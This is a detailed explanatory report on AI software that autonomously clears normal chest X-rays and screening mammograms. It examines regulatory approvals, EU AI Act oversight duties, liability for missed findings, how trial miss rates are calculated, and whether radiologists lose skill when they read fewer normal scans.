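People who need an X-ray for a job application are mostly healthy, and their X-rays may also show fewer abnormalities than those of hospital patients. This could raise the share of scans the AI clears. A less cautious threshold would also raise that share, but the AI would then miss more disease, and Oxipit gives the 80% clearance figure without a miss rate.

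A cautious threshold also leaves many normal scans for radiologists to read. In the Danish study, 309 of the 429 normal X-rays would still have gone to a radiologist. At Kaunas, if the company's figures hold, slightly more than half of the X-rays left for radiologists would be normal.

Another study suggests that AI could clear more. Plesner, a researcher on the study, told RSNA that AI could report over half of the normal chest X-rays in a hospital-based population, or more than 20% of all the X-rays, with fewer clinically relevant errors than in current practice. Plesner said hospitals should first try the model prospectively at one of the study's thresholds.

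Oxipit says a clinic goes through two trial stages before ChestLink reports alone. The company first runs the software on the clinic's old X-rays, perhaps two years' worth, to estimate how many it could clear and to look for possible misses. ChestLink then runs in the background while radiologists read everything, and staff examine each mismatch. This is a sensible way to start, but both stages compare the software with radiologists' reports, so nobody investigates a tumour that ChestLink and the radiologist both miss.

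### Three products with narrow permissions

IDx-DR was the first AI system to diagnose without a clinician in any field of medicine, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018 through its De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can lead to blindness. Primary care clinics are allowed to use it without a clinician interpreting the result, but it doesn't check for eye disease in general.

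IDx-DR is a weaker precedent for clearing scans than it appears. Few family doctors can grade retinal photographs, so the system mainly brought a test to places that had no reader, whereas an AI that clears a mammogram replaces readers who would otherwise have looked at it.

ChestLink came four years later. On 1 April 2022, HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* reported that it had received a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU safety law. The certificate describes a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device for chest X-ray analysis and reporting", according to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*. ChestLink may issue final reports on X-rays it finds normal, and a radiologist must report the rest.

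Oxipit gives two reasons for leaving the diagnosis of disease to radiologists: they often disagree about subtle findings, and they know the patient's history, whereas the software has only the image. History matters for normal X-rays too. If the request describes a heavy smoker who is coughing up blood, a radiologist may recommend a CT scan even though the X-ray looks clear. An automatic report leaves that decision to the doctor who ordered the X-ray.

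Vara received its certificate for "autonomous triage" of mammograms in September 2026. The AI may report examinations that it classifies as clearly normal, but only in organised screening, so it is not allowed to clear the mammogram of a woman who has found a lump. All other examinations must go to at least one radiologist, as MedTech Dive also reports.

"At least one" allows a very large cut in reading. If AI cleared half of a programme's mammograms and one person read each of the rest, 10,000 women would need 5,000 readings, a quarter of the 20,000 that double reading takes. A more cautious programme could still have two people read every scan the AI doesn't clear.

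The main published evidence behind Vara's certificate is PRAIM, which, as The Next Web points out, tested AI-supported double reading, not autonomous use. An outside assessor, which Vara has not named, approved autonomous use. The assessor may have had good unpublished data on this use, but screening programmes would need to see such data before relying on it.

### Where scans go out unread

The two Lithuanian clinics are the best candidates for real autonomous clearing. Kaunas City Polyclinic uses ChestLink in its occupational medicine centre, which examines employees, drivers and people travelling abroad. Oxipit reports that healthy patients there can go home without waiting for a radiologist's report. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* repeats this but attributes it to the company. The 26% in the table is the share ChestLink could clear of all 110,000 chest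 X-rays the clinic takes each year, not of the preventive checks the installation covers.

At Šeškinė, the head of radiology, Antanas Pempe, also says that the examining doctor can act on ChestLink's report immediately. But Lithuanian payment rules require a radiologist to sign off every report. A radiologist who opens the image before signing is still reading it, just later than usual, but if the radiologist signs without opening it, the AI has in effect cleared the scan alone. One of the clinic's radiologists told Oxipit that healthy chest X-rays have "no educational value". This directly challenges the worry about lost practice, though it is one person's opinion in a company's case study.

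Elsewhere, the announcements describe plans but don't establish that AI is clearing scans alone. According to Oxipit (2025), Unilabs, a large European diagnostics company, agreed in February 2025 to use Oxipit's software for "automated triage and second-reading", starting in Portugal. Oxipit's law firm, Sorainen, confirms that the agreement gives Unilabs an option to use the software throughout its European network. The option doesn't show that Unilabs has deployed the software across that network, and a clinic could use it for triage or second reading while radiologists continued to read every X-ray.

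The Norwegian pilot is clearly supervised. At the Vestre Viken health trust, ChestLink writes preliminary reports on normal X-rays for radiologists. The project's implementation leader, quoted by Oxipit (2025), calls use without radiologists' review a "future goal". The trust's experience with another AI product, BoneView, gives it reasons for caution. The Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Five Years That Transformed Patient Flow* describes what independent researchers found when they followed the trust's use of BoneView for five years. Clinicians wanted to test the AI on their own images because a CE mark wasn't enough to make them trust it. Emergency patients got answers sooner, but radiologists saved no time.

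Vara writes that mammography screening programmes "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow". Radiologists already use the company's software in at least half of Germany's screening programme, by Vara's own varying estimates, but those estimates don't measure how many mammograms go unread. Vara expects the certificate to give guideline writers something to assess and to make larger studies possible.

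The evidence for live clearing therefore comes almost entirely from Oxipit and the clinic staff it quotes, and it concerns mostly healthy people having routine checks. Routine checks are a reasonable place to start, but they are a poor test of whether clearing erodes expertise, because radiologists in those clinics still read the other chest X-rays, including normal ones.

### What a certificate leaves open

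Both products are in Class IIb under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which indicates medium to high risk. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, must certify such devices. Sectra (2026), the Swedish imaging company that bought Oxipit in April 2026, explains that the resulting CE mark allows sale across the European Economic Area.

Approval under device law only allows an AI system to be sold. National screening rules determine who must read a mammogram, and Vara acknowledges that some of them don't yet permit autonomous triage. Countries have no comparable screening programme for chest X-rays, but a payment rule like Lithuania's can keep a radiologist involved even if device law would let the AI work alone.

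The United States has moved more slowly. The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) asked the FDA to hold off on creating a route to market for autonomous radiology AI, including software that identifies normal scans. Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that one of their main reasons was the lack of research-based criteria for showing that such software would work equally well at different hospitals.

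The FDA's decisions in 2026 have kept radiologists involved in reading scans. In June it gave Aidoc's First Read a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but doesn't authorise sale. The software drafts chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*), but a radiologist gives final approval (Hall, 2026). In September the FDA cleared software that helps find and locate abnormalities (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*).

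The agency also refused a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, quotes the agency's reasoning that a company with one cleared device may still lack experience in developing such software.

The FDA does not appear to have authorised any system to clear chest X-rays or mammograms alone. Sectra still needs approvals to sell Oxipit's products outside Europe (Sectra, 2026), and Vara's claim to a world first implies that no American product had permission to clear mammograms. IDx-DR shows that the FDA has no general objection to diagnosis without a clinician, so a company with strong enough evidence might get authorisation.

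### Does watching the statistics count as human oversight?

The EU's AI Act will eventually add a second set of duties to European device certification. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that a notified body must assess, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. ChestLink and Vara's system both meet that definition. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Vara presents its monitoring system, ATMON, as its way of meeting this requirement.

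But the requirement isn't in force yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older clearing system indefinitely without it having to comply with Article 14, unless the system gets a major update.

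The duty could also shrink before it takes effect. A European Commission proposal of December 2025 would exempt AI medical devices from most of the Act, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*. The July regulation didn't go that far, but it lets the Commission limit requirements where device law already sets an equivalent standard. Arnold & Porter's lawyers expect the lasting answer to come from the separate revision of the device rules (*EU AI Act Omnibus*, 2026).

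If Article 14 applies as written, there is a good case that monitoring the system's statistics satisfies it. The article requires that people be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and stop it. It doesn't generally require anyone to check each result. It does require two people to confirm each match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, so its drafters could have written a similar rule for medical scans but didn't. Statistics can also expose problems that nobody would notice from single images, such as a drop in detection after a site installs new X-ray machines.

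The case against starts from another part of Article 14, which requires that the overseer be able to disregard or reverse the system's output in a particular situation. A radiologist who never looks at the scan can't reverse a false "normal" in time. Vara compares its system to an autopilot that hands control back to the pilot, but a pilot is on board for the whole flight, while no radiologist is present when the AI clears a scan.

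Small increases in missed cancers are also hard to detect statistically. Suppose a site screens 10,000 women a year and normally finds 60 cancers. If the AI starts clearing three more women with cancer each year, detection falls to 57. Chance alone moves the yearly count by about eight in either direction (the square root of 60), so the site would probably see nothing unusual, and the women would be diagnosed later.

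The permissive reading looks legally stronger, mainly because of the biometric rule. But even that reading requires a person with the competence and authority to step in, so monitoring software can't fill the role. In *Guiding AI in radiology*, a statement from the European Society of Radiology, Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2025) argue that the overseer should generally have training in the task the AI performs. For reading scans, that probably means a radiologist. They also warn that radiologists may lose skill and be unable to cope when the AI fails, and recommend regular training and recertification, with or without AI.

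The Act doesn't require any of that recertification. The July regulation also softened a related duty. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. The Commission must still issue guidelines on applying Article 14, which could settle whether monitoring is enough. If monitoring is enough, a service could comply with a good dashboard and a radiologist who hasn't read a normal mammogram in years.

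### Who answers for a missed finding?

When a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient's lawyer can ask whether a competent colleague would have seen it. If an AI cleared the scan alone, there is no radiologist's reading to judge, so the claim has to be against the hospital for using the AI or the manufacturer for selling it.

Kotter and colleagues read the AI Act as leaving responsibility with the medical side. A hospital or radiology practice that uses AI is a "deployer" and must follow the manufacturer's instructions, provide human supervision, keep records and tell patients that it uses high-risk AI. These duties also start in August 2028 for medical devices. A patient can cite them if a hospital cleared scans of a kind the certificate doesn't cover, or ignored a warning that performance had slipped. They don't make the hospital automatically liable for every cancer the system misses,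 because compensation for individual patients depends mostly on national law.

A claim against the manufacturer is difficult because a single miss doesn't prove a defect. A clearing system will miss some disease even when it works exactly as certified. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive helps patients somewhat, since it expressly treats software as a product and makes defects easier to prove in technically complex cases. But it covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and both ChestLink and Vara's system received their certificates earlier. A patient whose tumour was missed could therefore have no obvious party to sue if the hospital followed the instructions and the product performed as promised.

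Requiring a radiologist's signature, as the Lithuanian payment rules do, gives every report a responsible doctor. But if the doctor signs without looking at the scan, the patient has someone to blame and no extra chance of an early diagnosis, while the radiologist takes on the risk of an error without having had a chance to catch it. That arrangement would suit the manufacturer and the hospital, but radiologists have good reason to refuse it.

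## How often does AI clear a scan that is not normal?

In a large British test published in 2026, about one in 400 of the chest X-rays that an AI system classed as normal had an abnormality that mattered for the patient's care. In a Spanish breast screening trial, about one in 1,800 of the mammograms that the AI classed as normal came from a woman in whom radiologists found cancer. Both figures are probably too low, because they leave out most of the abnormalities that both the AI and the human readers missed. Published miss rates are hard to compare, since the same set of scans can yield rates that differ by a factor of 100.

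### Three miss rates from one trial

The British figure comes from *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a silent trial of a commercial system, Annalise CXR Enterprise. The AI scored 63,083 adult chest X-rays from five NHS hospital sites over 12 months in the background, while radiologists reported them as usual. It classified 12,422 of them, about 20%, as normal.

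For roughly 750 of those, the radiologist's report seemed to describe something abnormal. But the language software that sorted the reports into normal and abnormal had wrongly labelled 412 of them abnormal. Experts reviewed the rest and judged 31 to be clinically significant misses.

| What counts as a miss | Divided by | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any conflict with the radiologist's report (about 750) | 12,422 X-rays called normal | 6% |
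| A clinically significant miss (31) | 12,422 X-rays called normal | 0.25% |
| A clinically significant miss (31) | all 63,083 X-rays | 0.05% |

Storey and colleagues report the 0.05% figure, which is correct as a share of all the hospitals' X-rays. However, the AI classed 50,661 of those X-rays as abnormal, and a radiologist would have read them anyway. Only a scan that the AI classes as normal can be wrongly cleared, so a patient who received an automatic report would face the 0.25% risk. Dividing by all scans also makes systems that clear very few scans look safer. A system that cleared 5% of X-rays and got one in 100 of those wrong would also have a 0.05% error rate, although its normal reports would be wrong four times as often.

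*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that England takes more than 7 million chest X-rays a year. If AI cleared a fifth of them and one in 400 of the cleared scans was a significant miss, there would be about 3,500 significant misses a year. This is a crude extrapolation from one product at five sites. These would all be new mistakes, because the radiologist's report had described the finding in each of the 31 cases.

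Clearing scans can't by itself make up for the abnormal scans that the AI wrongly clears. The same radiologists still read the scans that the AI flags, and they will miss the same abnormalities in them as they would have without the AI. They will catch more only if something else helps them, such as marks that show where to look or more time for each remaining scan.

The miss rate depends as much on how serious a miss must be to count as on the denominator. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023) describes an earlier test on X-rays that family doctors had ordered. The software classed 20% as normal with high confidence and was wrong about 36 of them, which is 0.77% of all the X-rays and about 4% of those it called normal. The radiologists who audited the errors considered none of them clinically significant, so the rate would be zero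 if only clinically significant errors counted.

### Healthy populations make any system look accurate

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, a 2023 Danish study of ChestLink, covered 1,529 patients, 1,100 of whom had abnormal X-rays. ChestLink missed 10 of the abnormal X-rays, or about 1%. It would have cleared those 10 along with 120 normal X-rays, so about one in 13 of its normal reports would have been wrong.

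Only one of the ten misses was on an X-ray that the study's radiologists had labelled critical. The study also defined normal strictly. As Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, it counted an X-ray with any long-standing change or unusual anatomy as abnormal. They note that the profession has no agreed definition, and that what is normal in an elderly patient with chronic lung disease may not be normal in a healthy young one. Under a looser definition, a system can clear more scans, and some of its misses no longer count as misses.

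The share of wrong reports was this high mostly because the patients were so ill. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of AI that separates normal from abnormal chest X-rays. It lists the number of right and wrong calls in each study, calculated from published percentages where necessary. The table below shows six of the studies, and its first and last columns are calculated from those counts.

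| | X-rays that are abnormal | Sensitivity | Cleared X-rays that are abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, general population | 0.3% | 66.7% | 0.1% |
| United Arab Emirates, visa checks | 1.5% | 96.2% | 0.1% |
| South Korea, health screening | 11% | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| Netherlands, hospital patients | 13% | 92.0% | 2.0% |
| Singapore, hospital patients | 61% | 97.6% | 5.0% |
| Denmark, hospital patients | 72% | 99.1% | 7.7% |

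The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet 99.9% of the scans it cleared were normal (its negative predictive value). ChestLink missed fewer than one abnormal X-ray in 100 but has the worst figure in the last column. Anyone who chose a system by its negative predictive value would buy the Indian one. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* gives a smaller example from an emergency department, where AI had a negative predictive value of 99.7% for collapsed lung. Only four of the 346 patients had a collapsed lung, and the AI missed one of them.

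Vasilev and colleagues estimate the pooled sensitivity at 97.8% (confidence interval 94.8% to 99.1%). They conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice, but their evidence does not support this. They rate its certainty as low and judge five studies to be at high risk of bias, and only two of the 11 studies were prospective.

Some of the counts are also doubtful. The review relies heavily on a Moscow study of 575,549 X-rays, which Vasilev also led. In the review's table, that study has no false alarms and 45% of its X-rays are abnormal, though the review elsewhere gives 1% to 20% as the usual range for chest screening. Every X-ray that the AI held back seems to have been counted as abnormal, which would guarantee a specificity of 100% and inflate the sensitivity too. There were 290 known misses among the 315,491 cleared X-rays, or about one in 1,100, which is a more useful figure.

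### What AITIC found in the mammograms it would have cleared

The best trial of autonomous clearing in breast screening is AITIC, which Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues ran in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024. They applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. One was ordinary double reading without AI. In the other, mammograms with Transpara scores of 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. Each woman had both, so two people still checked for cancer in every mammogram the AI would have cleared.

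OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the fullest account of the results.

| | Double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms read by people | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

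The workload fell by 63.6%, detection rose by 15.2% (confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%), and recalls rose by 14.8% (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The trial's noninferiority margin, the largest increase in recalls it would accept, was set in advance at a relative 5%. The whole confidence interval for recalls is above that margin, so the increase was too large to meet the standard. AuntMinnie reported that recall met it, but the trial's abstract, in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), correctly states that it did not.

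The AI strategy recalled about 220 more women and found about 30 more cancers. It found 35% more carcinomas in situ and 10.1% more invasive cancers, so part of the increase may be overdiagnosis.

The gain in detection came from AI-supported reading, and clearing reduced it. The two strategies together found 252 cancers, of which ordinary double reading missed 54 and the AI strategy missed 24. Eleven of the 24 were among the 19,917 mammograms that the AI strategy cleared because of their low scores. The other 13 had higher scores, and radiologists in the AI strategy read them but passed them as normal. A screening service could use AI-supported reading without clearing any mammograms, and might then find some of the 11 cancers missed through clearing.

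*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), published by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it. The 11 leaves out 13 cancers that a like-for-like comparison would count. Including them brings the number missed with the AI strategy to 24, which is still fewer than 54.

There is a reasonable case for accepting the 11 missed cancers. Having two people read all the low-scoring mammograms would take 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each of those cancers. In the English data, a second reader found an extra cancer for every 1,280 readings, and many countries already consider that too expensive. A service that actually used the same hours elsewhere could probably find more cancers.

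The results differed by type of mammogram. About 45% of the women had digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into thin slices, and the rest had ordinary digital mammograms. Nearly all the extra cancers were found on ordinary mammograms, where detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recall by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, detection and recall stayed about the same, while the workload fell by 65.5%.

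Nine of the 11 cancers the AI cleared were on tomosynthesis exams. That is about one in 1,000 of the tomosynthesis exams it cleared, compared with one in 5,400 of the ordinary mammograms. Eleven cancers are too few to measure the difference precisely, but a clinic that uses tomosynthesis shouldn't rely on the trial's average. The rate for ordinary mammograms is close to the rate in PRAIM, where radiologists found cancer in about one in 5,800 mammograms tagged as normal.

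Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists in PRAIM recalled 3,067 women whose mammograms had the "normal" tag, 68 for every cancer they found. Clearing those mammograms would have missed 45 cancers and spared about 3,000 healthy women a recall.

### Cancers that nobody saw

Like PRAIM's count, AITIC's count of 252 cancers omits any that had a low AI score and that both radiologists read as normal. Some of these would be diagnosed later as interval cancers. OncoDaily notes that the paired design couldn't assess interval cancers, because every woman was screened with both strategies and a missed cancer couldn't be attributed to either one. Counting interval cancers among the 19,917 women with low scores would still show how many tumours both the AI and the radiologists missed.

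A British trial of chest X-rays suggests how many cancers this kind of counting can miss. In LungIMPACT, Woznitza and colleagues followed patients after 93,326 X-rays that family doctors had ordered at five NHS trusts. The trial tested whether moving suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue would speed up lung cancer diagnosis, and found that it did not. Because the researchers waited to see who was diagnosed, they could then check the AI result and the human report for each X-ray. The table covers all 558 people with lung cancer.

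| | Report abnormal | Report normal |
|---|---|---|
| AI abnormal | 450 | 53 |
| AI normal | 22 | 33 |

If the human report had been the reference standard, as it is in many studies, only the 472 cancers in the "report abnormal" column would have counted, and the AI would have missed 22 of them (4.7%). It actually called 55 of all 558 cancers normal (9.9%), so more than half of its misses would not have been counted.

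The formula for shared errors gives a correlation of about 0.4 between the AI's misses and the readers'. This is much higher than the near-zero correlation that the German mammography study seemed to show when it counted only the cancers somebody had found. The correlation may be somewhat lower for readers working alone, because the readers who wrote these reports could see the AI's findings and may have followed them. The software also wasn't set up to clear scans. Some of the tumours can't have been visible to anyone, since X-rays detect only about four in five lung cancers, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*.

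The 33 cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed count toward how often an AI's normal report is wrong. They don't count against replacing the radiologist on those X-rays, because the radiologist's report was normal too. The new harm from AI clearance would fall on the 22 people whose cancer only the radiologist's report picked up. Half of them were diagnosed within 50 days of the X-ray, while the median wait was 177 days when both the AI and the radiologist reported the X-ray as normal.

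A panel of experts is a better reference than a single routine report, but experts also miss things. LungIMPACT's reviewers re-examined 26,505 X-rays on which the AI and the report disagreed, and found nothing to act on in 21,511 of them. Doctors later diagnosed lung cancer in 57 of those cases. Storey and colleagues identified their 31 significant misses through expert review, but only of X-rays on which the AI and the radiologist disagreed. Nobody rechecked the about 11,700 X-rays that both had called normal.

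CT scans avoid some of this, since they show much that an X-ray can't. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* used them as the reference for 940 patients but excluded findings too faint for an X-ray, such as nodules under 6 mm. The exclusion is fair to the software, which can't find what isn't in the image, but it means that even software with a perfect score could clear a patient whose chest isn't healthy.

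Mammogram studies show a similar pattern when they count cancers in different ways. The Norwegian figure comes from *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*. The cancers in the Californian study came from a state registry, so they included those that the radiologists had missed. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports the sensitivity found in that study, and Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports the share of mammograms rated low risk.

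| | Mammograms rated low risk | Cancers counted | Share of those cancers rated low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 70% | found at screening | 1.8% |
| AITIC | 64% | found by either strategy | 4.4% |
| California, ordinary mammograms | 58% | diagnosed within a year | 6.0% |

The Californian system would have cleared the smallest share of mammograms, yet those mammograms included the largest share of cancers. Differences in the software and the women screened could explain some of that, but the Norwegian data show a similar pattern within a single study. In that study, 93% of the cancers found at screening were among the 10% of mammograms with the highest scores, compared with 38% of the interval cancers.

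Ridley, in *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*, describes an older Swedish simulation in which clearing the lowest-scoring 60% of mammograms missed none of the cancers found at screening. Clearing 70% missed 0.3% of them, and clearing 80% missed 2.6%. The sample had about 350 such cancers, so clearing 60% could have missed none by luck even if the true miss rate were nearly 1%. These figures exclude interval cancers.

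*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examines the cancers these studies leave out. Radiologists reviewed the screening exams of 46 women with interval cancers, and an AI system scored the same exams on the scale that AITIC used. The AI gave 27 of them a score of 8 or more, though it marked the wrong place in 11 of those. AITIC's rule would have cleared the 19 exams (41%) that scored below 8. The radiologists thought 18 of the 46 cancers had been visible enough that a reader had a good chance of catching them, but any reader, human or AI, might have missed the others.

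### Worse mistakes, or only different ones?

In a second Danish study, from 2024, Plesner and colleagues examined whether AI's mistakes are more dangerous than people's. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes how they tested a commercial tool at several thresholds on X-rays from 1,961 patients at four hospitals. Two chest radiologists labelled 1,231 of the X-rays "remarkable", meaning they showed something of clinical interest, and 730 "unremarkable".

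The tool could clear 24.5% of the unremarkable X-rays at 99.9% sensitivity and 52.7% at 98.0%. It clears about 180 unremarkable X-rays and misses one remarkable one at the higher sensitivity, compared with about 385 cleared and about 25 missed at the lower. Lowering the sensitivity therefore adds one miss for about every eight or nine additional unremarkable X-rays cleared.

To compare how serious the mistakes were, the researchers set the tool to the same sensitivity as the hospitals' own reports, 87.2%, so that each missed 158 X-rays. A chest radiologist then graded every miss without knowing whether the tool or a report had made it. A miss was critical if the finding would have led the radiologist to phone the referring doctor at once, check that the doctor had already acted on it, or recommend another scan. The tool had critical misses on 2.2% of the remarkable X-rays (about 27) and the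 reports on 1.1% (about 14), according to *AI Off-Label Tool Can Correctly Exclude Pathology in Chest Radiographs* (Gotkine, 2024).

Plesner attributes this to radiologists interpreting an image in light of the patient's situation, which the AI doesn't do. A radiologist who leaves an old scar out of a report may have sensibly judged that the doctor doesn't need to know about it, but an AI that misses a finding hasn't made that judgment. Plesner concludes that an AI has to be more sensitive than a radiologist just to do as well.

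A sensitivity of 87.2% is too low for clearing scans. At thresholds suitable for clearing, the tool made fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports did. This comparison favors the tool, because it can pass any difficult X-ray to a person, while the radiologist has to decide. The comparison in the 2023 study favors ChestLink for the same reason. The radiologists' reports in that study caught only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays, far fewer than ChestLink did, but ChestLink also flagged most of the normal ones.

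In individual cases, the tool, the radiologist or both missed an abnormality. In a 67-year-old woman, the radiologist reported a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining and sent her for a CT scan, but the tool missed it when set to 98.0% sensitivity. In a 30-year-old woman, the radiologist missed enlarged lymph nodes that the tool flagged at every threshold. Both missed a faint rib fracture in a 49-year-old woman.

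Several studies find that the abnormalities AI misses tend to be hard for people to see too. Storey and colleagues report that most of the missed findings were subtle or overlapped with other structures. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI models on 1,847 Japanese screening X-rays with suspected lung cancer. All three found more of the suspicious spots than the doctors who had read the X-rays first, but their detection rates fell as the spots became fainter, most steeply between "subtle" and "very subtle". An expert second reader had defined which spots counted, so the results leave out any that the expert overlooked.

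ScreenPoint Medical reports that in AITIC, ten of the 11 cancers that the AI cleared (91%) were each noticed by only one of the two radiologists. Those tumours were evidently hard to see, and a single reader would have missed about half of them. A service that uses one reader would therefore miss fewer additional cancers by letting AI clear these mammograms than a service that uses two.

But AI sometimes misses obvious abnormalities too. *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* describes an older British test in which the software missed 34 lung cancers, 22 of them visible on the X-ray. Fourteen of the 22 were masses more than 3 cm across, and in four the cancer had blocked an airway and part of the lung had collapsed. The software was built to find small nodules, so it may have missed the large masses because they didn't resemble nodules.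 Modern clearing systems cover many more findings. But few radiologists would make these mistakes, and a low average miss rate wouldn't show whether a system makes them.

*Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) also cautions that good results on common abnormalities can hide poor results on rare ones, and that small, localised findings such as nodules and fractures may be harder for AI to detect than widespread ones such as fluid in the lungs. A system could have 98% sensitivity overall and still miss a large share of small tumours if they made up only a small part of the abnormalities it had to find.

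Vasilev and colleagues propose having two independent AI systems check each X-ray and clearing it only if both classify it as normal. They expect this to eliminate clinically significant errors. It would catch some, such as a large mass that only one system misses. But two systems that are both bad at detecting faint spots will often miss the same spot, for the same reason that two radiologists do.

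### Tests in which a mistake harmed no one

No patient in the Danish studies, Storey's trial or AITIC went home because an AI had called their scan normal. The Danish researchers ran the software on old X-rays, and radiologists read every scan in Storey's trial and AITIC. MASAI let AI change how women's scans were read, but at least one radiologist still read each scan. Nash and colleagues write that UK radiation rules currently require a person to sign off each report, so reporting by AI alone isn't legal there.

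These designs protect patients and are a sound way to estimate how often the AI and a radiologist disagree, but they can't measure what happens after a false "normal". A man with a cough might accept the result and wait until he is much worse, or his doctor might distrust it and order a CT scan the same week. The harm from a missed tumour depends heavily on which of these happens. That harm could change once doctors know that no radiologist looked at the scan, because they might become more suspicious of normal reports or get used to them.

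These results may also not hold at another hospital or with another product. AITIC tested one version of Transpara, which ScreenPoint Medical notes isn't certified for clearing scans, in one screening unit. Storey's five sites all used the same system. Yoshida and colleagues tested three models from one company on the same X-rays, and the share of suspicious spots the models found ranged from 62.5% to 77.3%. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* warns against treating current systems as interchangeable for ruling out disease. A hospital that buys a different system from the one in a trial, or installs a new version, doesn't know the system's miss rate until somebody reads a large number of the scans it has cleared.

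## How much does a reader's skill depend on reading many normal scans?

Someone has to be skilled enough to see what an AI system missed, and people who read screening mammograms get nearly all their practice on normal scans. If a reader reads 5,000 mammograms a year, about 32 would show cancer, at the rate of 6.3 per 1,000 that ordinary double reading found in AITIC, the Spanish trial of leaving low-scoring mammograms unread. If the reader's service adopted AITIC's rule and everyone's reading fell by 63.6%, this reader would read about 1,820. Those would still include all 32 cancers if the AI cleared none of them, and about 30 if it cleared the same share of cancers as in the trial.

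The reader therefore still sees the cancers but reads about 3,180 fewer normal scans a year. Whether this reduces their skill depends on what readers learn from normal scans. The evidence on that is indirect, because in ordinary practice anyone who reads more scans also sees more cancers and gets more feedback.

### How readers learn to see

Psychologists who study radiologists usually describe reading a scan as a quick impression followed by a search. Readers first learn what healthy anatomy looks like across many different people. That knowledge lets an experienced reader sense almost at once whether an image looks wrong, then check the suspicious places and decide whether each is a tumour or a harmless variation. In experiments by Karla Evans, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, radiologists who saw a mammogram for a fraction of a second could tell normal from abnormal better than chance, even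 when they couldn't say where the abnormality was.

Nodine, Kundel and colleagues (1996), in *Nature of expertise in searching mammograms for breast masses*, timed how quickly different people found masses. Specialist mammographers were fastest. Residents (doctors training in radiology) spread their attention more widely, across both possible masses and irregularities in the surrounding breast tissue. Laypeople lost time on bright blobs.

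The residents' difficulty is the most relevant result for autonomous clearing. They had learned enough to notice variation in breast tissue but not enough to ignore it. We would expect this if readers learn what to dismiss by reading normal scans, but the experiment compared groups and didn't test how the mammographers had learned.

People can learn some of the skill quickly. In *Expertise in categorizing mammograms* (1994), Davies, Sowden and colleagues found that people with no experience could classify mammograms well above chance after a few hours' training. Experts still did better than them on a simulated task where knowledge of anatomy and disease didn't help. Years of reading mammograms may have sharpened the experts' perception, or people with unusually good perception may be more likely to become experts.

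Reaching a professional standard takes far longer. *How experience and training influence mammography expertise* (1999) tested 19 residents, three experienced mammographers and nine technologists on 150 mammograms, a third of which showed malignant tumours. Nodine and Mello-Thoms (2000), in *The Nature of Expertise in Radiology*, cite 1999 research that found residents finishing their training were significantly less accurate than the average of a large national sample of American radiologists. They argue that expertise comes largely from reading a massive number of cases. They may well be right, but those cases include many cancers as well as many normal scans, and radiologists also get feedback during the years it takes to read them.

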